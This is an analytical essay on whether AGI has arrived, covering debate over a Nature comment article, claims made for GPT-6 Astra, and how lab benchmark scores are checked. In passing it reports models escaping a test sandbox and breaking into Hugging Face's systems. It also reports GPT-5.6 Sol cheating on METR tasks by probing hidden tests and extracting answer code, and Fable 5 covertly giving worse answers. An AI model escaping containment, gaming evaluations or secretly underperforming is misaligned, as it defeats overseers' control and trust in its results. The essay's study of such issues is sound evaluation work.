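If Patel is right, companies will find many uses for current models without getting the full value of an employee from them. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, is consistent with this. It reported in August 2026 that 40% of companies with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, meaning extending their use beyond trials, up from 27% a year earlier. According to Tech.eu, 80% of the 1,719 executives surveyed said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had contributed anything to their organisation's earnings, essentially the same share as the year before.

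The two trends contradict each other less than they seem to. The 40% is for large companies, while the 37% is for all respondents. The earnings question also covers every use of AI and records only whether there was any effect, so a company would answer "yes" both times if AI added 1% to its earnings last year and 5% this year. Even with a perfectly random sample, 1,719 answers would leave a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points, so the survey could miss a small rise.

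Several other causes could keep earnings flat even if models learned perfectly on the job. A company pays for software, staff training and computing when it introduces agents, and may see the benefits only after it has reorganised the work, as factories did with electric motors. If an analyst finishes a report in two hours instead of three, the firm earns no more unless it uses the extra hour or employs fewer analysts. If competitors save the same amount, they may all have to cut their prices, and their customers get the benefit. If the models are unreliable, the firm also has to pay people to check their work. Suitable software may not exist yet either. One reader on the Dwarkesh Podcast site pointed out that Claude Code took serious engineering to build, and that without such tools people would wrongly conclude that the best models were useless for programming.

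Patel calls slow adoption an excuse for abilities that models lack. He borrows Byrnes's argument that AGI should be able to fit into an economy quickly, as skilled immigrants do. An AGI could read a company's messages and files within minutes, and an employer could deploy more copies of a proven model. Patel also argued in December 2025 that AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude too low for their models to be AGI, given that office workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. The gap was closer to three orders of magnitude, because OpenAI alone was then earning more than $20 billion a year.

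This is a good reason to think that current models lack something important, but it doesn't identify what. A model that remembered everything and still made a serious mistake every fortnight would also be hard to employ. To separate the causes, a company could give the same agent to two groups of similar teams for six months, letting one group's agents keep their notes and corrections and making the other's start afresh every week. If Patel is right about what makes employees valuable, the first group should save increasingly more labour than the second, especially in work such as managing long-standing clients. If both groups save about the same amount, something other than memory is probably limiting the agents, or their notes are too poor to be a fair substitute for learning.

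## Claims that AGI has arrived

Some researchers and executives argue that AGI already exists, even though released models do not retain what they learn during use. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft came close to claiming this in March 2023 in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), they gave GPT-4 unfamiliar tasks in mathematics, programming, medicine and law, and argued from the results that it had a form of general intelligence. They called it an early and incomplete version of AGI, and listed long-term memory and continual learning among the things it lacked. Microsoft had by then invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, GPT-4's developer. Outsiders could not repeat the tests because Bubeck's team had used an unreleased version of the model.

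### The argument in *Nature*

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment article published in *Nature* in February 2026, argued that current language models are already AGI, without the qualifier "incomplete". Its four authors, all at the University of California San Diego, work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science.

They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do. They then describe it in terms of breadth, meaning abilities in several domains such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in each. They accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but think clear cases are enough to guide a judgment. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes two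 such cases, that people have general intelligence and that a pocket calculator lacks it however well it calculates.

Erika Johnson, who wrote about the article for the university, lists what the four do not require. A generally intelligent system can make mistakes, be unable to do some tasks, work quite differently from a brain, and be no better than people. They sort the evidence into three levels:

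- **Turing test:** basic literacy and adequate conversation
- **Expert:** gold medals in academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning
- **Superhuman:** revolutionary scientific discoveries

They judge that the best models have reached the expert level, and they do not require the superhuman one because few people reach it.

The step from this evidence to general intelligence is an inference to the best explanation. People judge that a colleague understands her work without looking inside her head. They infer it from what she says and the problems she solves, because understanding explains her behaviour better than luck or memorised answers would. Chen and colleagues argue that machines should be judged the same way, and that language models have already provided more evidence than anyone demands from a person.

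Comparing a model with one person is a good way to remove unfair demands. Google DeepMind's "Competent" level is too strict a test of whether AI is as generally intelligent as an individual human, since few people would reach it.

A list of impressive successes does not show that a model can do "almost all" cognitive tasks. An olympiad medal is strong evidence that a teenager has other abilities, but much weaker evidence that a model does, if its abilities are as uneven as GPT-5's. Chen and colleagues treat the two cases alike, so they assume that a model's abilities are correlated roughly as a person's are. That assumption is a large part of what they need to prove.

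The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a related objection in a comment on Daily Nous. He compared the inference to judging fruit in a grocery shop. A quick look is normally enough, but not if the shopper knows that many people have been making convincing imitations. Judging language models requires similar caution because engineers built them to produce humanlike text.

Suppose a person with general ability would answer an unusual physics question correctly 80% of the time, and a person without it 2% of the time. A correct answer from a person then favours general ability by 40 to 1. If a model without general ability could get it right 60% of the time because its training included many similar questions, a correct answer from a model favours general ability by only 4 to 3. A fair comparison may therefore require more evidence from a model than from a person.

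Maudlin goes too far when he argues that behaviour alone could never be enough to establish intelligence. He points out that a huge look-up table could in principle contain a good reply to every typed conversation without being intelligent. Good replies therefore do not logically guarantee intelligence, but intelligence can still be the best explanation for them. There are 10³⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 words from a vocabulary of 1,000, and only about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, so no real model can be such a table. Maudlin replies that language models prove an unintelligent system can be much smaller than the table, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent.

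### Learning, agency and bodies

Chen and colleagues answer ten objections. The one closest to the question of lasting learning is that children learn concepts from a few examples, while language models need vast amounts of data. They reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given standard is as good as one who reached it in a year.

The reply is true of the two players' chess. But if both took up an unfamiliar game, most people would expect the faster learner to master it first, and Chollet's definition of intelligence measures this difference. The reply is convincing only to someone who already accepts that intelligence is a level of skill and not the speed of acquiring it. It also leaves out what the players learn after they reach that standard. Both players will remember the games they play next week, while a model with fixed weights will retain nothing from its later games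 unless software stores them.

David Duffy, another commenter on Daily Nous, compares this weakness to Korsakoff's syndrome, which severely damages memory, and does not think it rules out general intelligence. Henry Molaison's above-average test score supports him. But "almost all cognitive tasks" include following an instruction that a colleague gave days earlier, and many jobs consist largely of such tasks. Chen and colleagues' conclusion is much easier to accept under their breadth-and-depth description than under the definition they started from.

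Another objection is that language models do not set their own goals. Chen and colleagues agree that they don't, but compare a model to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked. Will Conner, commenting on the same page, thinks general intelligence plausibly requires forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them adaptively. The oracle is a good counterexample to the claim that all intelligence requires initiative, but it does not show that language models meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter, which requires "highly autonomous" systems.

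Chen and colleagues also deny that intelligence requires a body. People would call an alien intelligent if it communicated only by radio, they argue, and the physicist Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not reduce his intelligence. They attribute the opposite view to a bias towards humans. The philosopher Daniel Story finds this puzzling, since Chen and colleagues defined general intelligence by what humans can do. If "cognitive tasks" include controlling one's movements, the alien fails the definition. They could exclude physical tasks, as Google DeepMind did, but they would then be choosing a definition rather than correcting a bias.

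The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) describes a similar shift from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The change matters because AGI has acquired other meanings. A reader could agree that a model has broad abilities and still doubt that it could replace an accountant.

Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, calls it circular to build a system to pass a test of humanlike language and then treat passing it as evidence of intelligence. This is a strong objection to relying on the Turing test, but a weaker one for tasks with an independent measure of success. Salvaggio himself accepts one such measure, which is whether computer code runs.

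### Two replies in *Nature*

The journal published a short response by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Gary Marcus, who set out their case at greater length on Marcus's website. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they accuse Chen and colleagues of changing the definition of AGI. They argue that the term originally meant robust, flexible competence in new situations, and that good scores on chosen tasks are no substitute for it.

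The history partly supports the critics. The definition in Goertzel and Pennachin's book required an AGI to learn to solve new problems, but it was too vague to serve as a fixed standard. The critics also treat definitions based on economic work as a later distortion, but Gubrud's original definition is close to an economic one.

Their objection that developers train models for the benchmarks is more convincing. They cite medical tests by Gu and colleagues in which models became unstable after small changes to the questions, but stayed accurate without key inputs such as the patient's scan, which means they did not get those answers by reading the scan.

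The critics also argue that behaviour cannot establish intelligence, because different processes can produce the same output. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they had not seen before, but nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason flexibly. Loru and colleagues compared language models with people who rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often matched, but where the evidence was mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident answers.

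Both examples are evidence that better tests are needed, but neither shows that examiners need to look at the mechanism. An experimenter could find the limits of the pigeons' ability by giving them a different kind of problem, and Loru's team detected the models' overconfidence by looking at more of their behaviour. The critics also cite Legg and Hutter's definition as part of the original standard, which counts only the rewards an agent earns, by whatever means. Calling models "statistical approximation", as the critics do, therefore does not show that they lack intelligence by that definition.

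Some of their evidence is also weak or out of date. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but even very capable systems could have a small effect if adoption is slow. They play down proofs of several open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős as fast recombination of known techniques. That was reasonable for those problems, but AI companies have since claimed much harder results. They also write that models lack persistent goals, but in July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a restricted test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). That took sustained effort towards a goal, although people had set the original task.

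In the other reply, a letter titled *AI and the human mind*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) argues that people and language models are not comparable black boxes. He argues that nobody fully understands how the mind produces intelligent behaviour, so there is no rival explanation for that behaviour. Engineers, however, built language models and know that they operate by statistical optimisation of token prediction. He considers this enough to explain what models do without adding intelligence.

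Vannacci is right that the two cases differ in what is known about them. But token prediction explains a model's answers only very generally. An engineer cannot tell from the loss formula and the training text which calculations lead a model to solve one new geometry problem and fail at another. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, told Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how these abilities emerged.

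Vannacci says AGI is possible in principle, but would require behaviour that a system's known mechanism cannot fully account for. The behaviour of any computer program follows from its instructions and inputs, so no program whose workings were fully known could pass this test. The test relies on the assumption that mechanism and intelligence are competing explanations, but a mechanism might produce intelligence. People would still be intelligent if neuroscientists explained every human answer in terms of cells and chemistry, so a complete explanation of a program's answers would not settle whether it is intelligent.

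### What OpenAI and Nvidia claimed for Astra

The claims for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 came with much less supporting argument. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended a press briefing on 3 September with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried reports that Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He also made weaker statements. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes him as predicting that people would look back on AGI as having arrived "about this time", possibly with this model, and Siegler reports that he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing".

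News reports supplied different definitions. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) used the one from OpenAI's website, systems that are generally smarter than humans. Fortune (2026) cited an older definition based on "all economically valuable work", which is stricter than the Charter's "most". Brockman connected the new era with computer use, a model's ability to operate ordinary software. This skill is important for office work, but it is not sufficient for AGI under any of the main definitions.

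OpenAI did not formally declare Astra to be AGI. The opening of its launch page describes Astra as the world's most intelligent and best-aligned model and lists its benchmark scores, including 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but does not call it AGI. This let the company benefit from its president's remark without stating a definition that outsiders could check. Brockman has an interest in the claim because OpenAI sells access to Astra and needs investors' money to train its successors.

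Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X on 6 September that AGI had arrived with Astra. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reports that he credited more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips and mentioned 400,000 more to come. He had deleted an earlier version of the post that gave the number used as 300,000. He was advertising his own product, and Nvidia is also an investor in OpenAI.

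*AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Huang had declared AGI twice before. In March he had accepted a test based on building a billion-dollar company, but his September post did not mention that test. Brockman shared the post and added that the AGI era had begun "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one". If the claim is equally true of all three models, Astra's results can hardly be the evidence for it.

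Roytburg also looked at how investors reacted, since they lose money if they are wrong. Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the next trading day, but this is weak evidence because share prices depend on so many other things. The economist Basil Halperin suggested watching real interest rates, which are rates adjusted for inflation. By his rule of thumb, they should rise by about one percentage point for each extra point of expected economic growth. Astra's release had little effect on them. He cited work by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term Treasury yields fell by more than a tenth of a point on average around major model releases. This is evidence that investors do not expect explosive economic growth soon, though they could still believe that Astra met a definition of AGI based on mental abilities.

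### Marcus's ten tasks

Marcus objected that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition, and called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". He countered with a list of ten tasks. It comes from a bet that Marcus and Brundage made at the end of 2024, at odds of 10 to 1. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, wins if AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027:

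1. Follow a new film, laugh at the right moments and explain the characters' motives
2. Do the same for a new novel, including what the text only implies
3. Write engaging short biographies without inventing facts
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
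7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help
8. Write film scripts good enough for an Oscar, on the same terms
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, on the same terms
10. Turn any written mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check

Business Today (2026) reports that Marcus thinks Astra has done one or two of the tasks. *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes him as having written, around the time of the launch, that no AI had yet done any of them as far as he knew. No panel of judges seems to have assessed Astra, so both statements are one critic's impression. Several of the tasks would be easy to check. For example, a law professor could give Astra 50 cases and look up every precedent in its briefs.

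Roytburg presents the list as a practical version of the AGI Score's standard, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The list cannot have been written for that purpose, because the bet is older than the score. Hardly any well-educated adult could win a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel, and readers of the original bet complained that those three tasks were close to superintelligence. An AI can fail two of the three, though, and still meet the bet's threshold of eight tasks.

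Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* also complains that the goals for AGI drift towards superintelligence. It points out that Marcus helped write the AGI Score and then argued from the harder list. Forrester sells advice about technology, and it bases its claim that AGI has arrived on criteria it wrote in August 2025. Marcus also has a stake, since his reputation rests partly on his doubts about language models and he would lose the bet. But he published his list before the models he is judging existed, so he did not choose it to exclude Astra.

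### Claims since October

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, still places AGI in the future. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that in October he expected it in two or three years, down from the five to ten years he gave in December 2025. In April he named continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems. He competes with OpenAI, so he has a reason not to concede that Astra is AGI. He has also acknowledged that he uses urgent language partly to make governments take the technology seriously.

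In November the claims extended to superintelligence. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Two days later Elon Musk wrote that "undeniable superintelligence has arrived", according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). He did not say which model he meant, and his company SpaceX sells its own AI.

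It was still unclear a week later whether the proof had been verified. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, reported on 23 November that nobody had checked it, while VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) called it machine-verified on 27 November. VentureBeat added that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. If the proof is correct and Claude did most of the work, Claude would reach Chen and colleagues' superhuman level in mathematics. The proof would be evidence of extraordinary depth in that field, but almost no evidence that Claude's abilities are broad.

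Yann LeCun replied to Musk that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes a reader's answer that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. As with Chollet's formula, the comparison depends on how much earlier experience counts. LeCun now runs a company developing an alternative to language models, so he gains if people doubt them.

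Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave the most detailed argument for the other side. Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* reports his view that models have had enough raw intelligence for everyday business and engineering since late 2024, when they mastered a difficult school mathematics competition. He wrote that they lacked specialised knowledge, context and know-how. Wang treats these gaps as practical obstacles separate from intelligence. But Dwarkesh Patel thinks employees acquire the same knowledge, context and know-how by learning on the job, and a definition of AGI based on doing the job has to include them as requirements.

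### Astra measured against the definitions

The table applies the main definitions to Astra as OpenAI released it, with fixed weights. "Untested" means that no published result settles the question.

| Definition of AGI or related milestone | Evidence about Astra | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter: outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's demonstrations, such as formatting a contract, laying out a circuit board and drafting a tax return | Untested | Nobody has listed the work or compared Astra with the people who do it |
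| OpenAI's website: generally smarter than humans | Brockman's opinion | Untested | There is no test |
| Reported 2023 contract condition: able to generate about $100 billion in profits | No published forecast for Astra | Untested | It depends on future prices and costs |
| Huang's test in March: builds a billion-dollar company | No known company | Untested | Nobody has reported a serious attempt |
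| Google DeepMind's Competent AGI | High scores on many separate benchmarks | Untested | The set of tasks does not exist yet |
| AGI Score of 100% | No official score | Not met | Fixed weights give zero for long-term memory storage unless testers allow notes |
| Burnell and colleagues: above the human median in all ten faculties, as Kahn reads them | No profile | Untested | Good tests are missing for several faculties |
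| Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence | None | Untested | Nobody can calculate it, and it has no human threshold |
| ARC Prize: acquires any human skill as efficiently as a human | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness | Untested | The games cover a narrow range of skills |
| Metaculus's first general AI | No known robot assembly or two-hour Turing test | Untested | One system must pass all four tests |
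| Forecasting Research Institute: beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | No known comparison across occupations | Untested | The panel has not announced a verdict on Astra |
| AI Impacts' HLMI: does every task better and more cheaply than workers | Strong results with software, none for most physical work | Not met | Failing at one kind of task is enough |
| Patel: completely automates about 95% of office jobs | No automation on this scale | Not met | People still do most of this work |
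| Chen and colleagues: enough breadth and depth | Expert-level results in several fields | Met | They judged that weaker models already qualified |
| Marcus and Brundage: eight of ten tasks | One or two, by Marcus's count | Not met | Independent judges have not confirmed the count |

Astra clearly meets only one of the definitions, and the people who proposed it had already applied it to earlier models. Even under that definition, the judgment covers only Astra's breadth and depth. Nobody has measured whether Astra can do almost all human cognitive tasks.

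The four failures have different causes, and lasting learning would not fix them all. A version of Astra that remembered everything would still be unable to do most physical work, so it would fail AI Impacts' definition. It might do better on Patel's definition, though companies would need time to reorganise. It could gain up to ten points on the AGI Score for memory storage.

Halperin asked GPT-5.6, an older OpenAI model, to move his iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. One anecdote about an earlier model cannot settle anything about Astra, but a test of office work might turn out similarly. An examiner should therefore record how many minutes of human help each finished task required.

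The AGI Score's memory tasks would be cheaper to run. A small team could give them to Astra twice, once with its saved notes and once without.

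## How laboratories' evidence of progress is checked

OpenAI itself measured many of the scores it published for GPT-6 Astra. Even an honestly reported score can mislead if the tasks are faulty or the model found a way to pass them without solving them. Outsiders can check for these problems, but they often need the laboratory's help.

### Faulty tasks

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, became a standard test of how well models program. To make it, OpenAI had experts review 1,699 older problems and discard the flawed ones. Each of the 500 problems in the set is a real bug report or feature request from one of 12 open-source projects. The model receives the description and the old code, then writes a change. It passes if hidden tests of the new behaviour succeed and nothing that worked before has broken.

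Many faulty problems remained in SWE-bench Verified after the first review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. In one, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", but the description doesn't mention that name, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once. The description covers one of them, but the tests check all three.

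The 59.4% is a share of only the problems that were hard for o3, and amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set. If those 82 were impossible and the rest were sound, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, perhaps because few solvable problems were left.

But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 percentage points to its score. On one of them, its private reasoning included details from the project's release notes, which helped it identify a setting that the hidden tests required. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems. All three could reproduce parts of some problems or their original solutions, so they had evidently seen that material in training. Because faulty tests lower a score and remembered solutions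 raise it, nobody can tell from a published score how well the model programs.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer study. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 of them broken, while a separate team of engineers found 249.

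The best score had reached 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. With roughly 30% of the tasks broken, a score that high means models must have been passing many of the broken ones. Some tests are too lenient and accept an incomplete solution. Models may also have copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied them from the projects' records of past changes.

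In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit group, says it reproduced OpenAI's reported results for GPT-5.4. This is good evidence that OpenAI reported its score accurately, but CAIS used the same tasks, so repeating the test would not have revealed the faulty ones.

Private problems are harder to copy but can still have wrong answers. In FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, a model answers each problem by submitting a short program, and software checks the program's output. Epoch AI once knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and cautiously assumed a rate of 10%. In May 2026 it announced on the page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final figure, given in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, was 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12. In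 Tier 4, the hardest part, it corrected or removed 19 of 50.

If all 19 had caused correct answers to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on the old Tier 4, and Astra could not have reached its 98%. All models' scores rose after the correction, but their ranking stayed broadly similar, according to Epoch AI's posts collected in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The old scores were therefore a reasonable guide to which model was better, but they understated how close the models were to solving everything.

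FrontierMath raises a different concern because OpenAI helped fund it and has exclusive access to some of the problems. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports results that can be used to check whether this access helped. OpenAI had the questions and solutions for 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems in that test, and Epoch AI had withheld the other 20. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 and 10 of the 20. Training on the 28 would probably have led to a higher success rate on those than on the other 20, although the two groups may differ in difficulty.

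Epoch AI has also assembled 68 unsolved problems for which a model must write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This removes the risk of a wrong answer key, but the problems themselves can still be mistranslated into Lean. Epoch AI used AI to translate 18 of them and warns that errors may remain.

### Time horizons and cheating

A model can also pass a well-designed task without doing the work. METR had this problem when it tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which put o3's horizon at around 110 minutes and found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

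METR hires professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has the model attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

odds of success = (h / t)^β

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β controls how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 8 hours and β is 1. On a two-hour task, the odds are 4 to 1, so the model should succeed 80% of the time. On a 32-hour task it should succeed 20% of the time.

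The eight hours in an eight-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models are typically several times faster on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so the chance of success on a particular eight-hour task can be higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most office work lacks.

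The professionals are new to each project, so a two-hour task in METR's measurements is one that takes a new employee two hours, not someone who knows the project well. This matters for Patel's argument about learning on the job, because a model could have a time horizon of several weeks and still be no better at a firm's work after a year there than when it started.

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out about tests that it was not supposed to see. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depends heavily on how it scores such attempts:

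| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The estimates differ so much because only a few tasks are long enough to show where Sol's success rate falls to half. After discarding the cheating attempts, METR had no data for several of these tasks. The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

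METR normally counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that this rule puts Sol roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The rule seems best for an employer who wants the work done as instructed, but it may understate Sol's ability, because a model that takes the answer might have been able to work it out. Counting cheating as success is harder to defend, since finding a hidden answer may take much less skill than doing the task.

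METR considers none of the three estimates robust, and says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It still judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, but based this partly on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. Closing the loopholes and having Sol attempt the same tasks again would be a better test.

### The obstacles to testing Claude Fable 5

OpenAI had given METR access to Sol before release, along with a "railfree" version, which presumably had fewer safeguards. Independent testers had more trouble testing Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was a public version of Claude Mythos 5 with added programs, called classifiers, that screened each request for subjects such as cybersecurity, biology and the development of AI models.

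*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests in place of Fable, and Claude Code recorded the switch only in a separate log. Testers who used Anthropic's API, which connects other companies' software to its models, got a refusal instead. They could count the refusal as a failure or send the question to Opus 4.8.

Vals AI, another testing company, published Fable's scores with and without Opus 4.8's help. The overall score hardly changed, from 75.14% with help to 74.92% without it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and from second place to 94th. The higher GPQA score includes Opus 4.8's answers, while the lower one counts as failures many questions that the underlying model could probably have answered. The lower score is still a fair description of what a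 scientist would have got from Fable alone.

Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Fable first on its Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests, with a score of 64.9, but Opus 4.8 had taken over from Fable on about 8% of the tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, the testers separated out the tasks that Fable had done alone. Fable passed 22.8% of these, compared with 23.8% for GPT-5.5. Leaving out the other tasks, which had been flagged, could skew the result because they included science questions, which may be easier or harder than the rest.

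Under an early safeguard, Fable gave deliberately worse answers to some requests about developing AI models without telling the user. Data Science Dojo, a training company, cites Anthropic's estimate that this affected around 0.03% of traffic. Few benchmark results would have changed, but someone testing AI research skills could not have known which answers to exclude. Anthropic later replaced the safeguard with a switch to an Opus model.

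Anthropic also required users to let it keep their requests and the model's answers for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its official tests under this rule, because its secret puzzles would have been stored on Anthropic's computers. Claude Opus 5 came out in July without the rule, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, and ARC Prize tested the model.

### Laboratories' measurements of their own progress

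OpenAI changed some of its figures for Astra around the launch. Live Science reports that an advance copy of the announcement gave a score of 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, while the published page gave 99.9%. ARC Prize had obtained both scores with the same harness, at two settings for reasoning effort, so OpenAI may just have replaced one with the other. The company also changed the reported rate at which Astra invents facts from 4.2% to 2.0%, then changed it back.

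Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford University, suspect that OpenAI repeated tests with slightly different settings to find the best results. This can raise a score even when the model is no better. If random variation typically moves a result by one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. To correct for this, a reader would need to know how many runs OpenAI made. Live Science also reports that Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI's own tests showed broad improvement.

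Outsiders have even less evidence to check when a laboratory measures how much of its own research AI can do. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI used the term for a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and choose the priorities. Help Net Security reported that, among the tasks lasting four to eight hours that the system completed successfully, more than half still needed human intervention.

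Later that month, Anthropic announced that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made the ratings. The increase is probably more reliable than the 26% figure, because a rater that is too generous in both months will still detect a large change. But the ratings cannot show that the research is better or faster.

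In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the best models had saturated Anthropic's task-based tests of research ability, so the company was less sure of its assessment that the risk from automated research was low.

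The 26% is consistent with this modest acceleration. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and nothing else changed, the rest would take 74% of the original time, making research about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Claude also helps with work that it doesn't lead, which would add to the speedup.

In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February report, METR had already concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated R&D was very low. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks may not reflect how much research AI has automated. They propose tracking how automation affects AI progress and whether people can still oversee the work as it speeds up.

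Randomised trials may not reliably measure how much AI speeds up programmers. In these trials, programmers submit a list of tasks, and a random draw decides which ones they may do with AI. In a progress report, METR (2026) found that some programmers now leave out the tasks where AI helps most, which makes AI look less useful than it is. One programmer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI, for fear of having to spend 20 hours on them without it. METR also found that many programmers run several agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task harder to interpret.

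Kirgis and colleagues tested the quality of AI agents' research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both.

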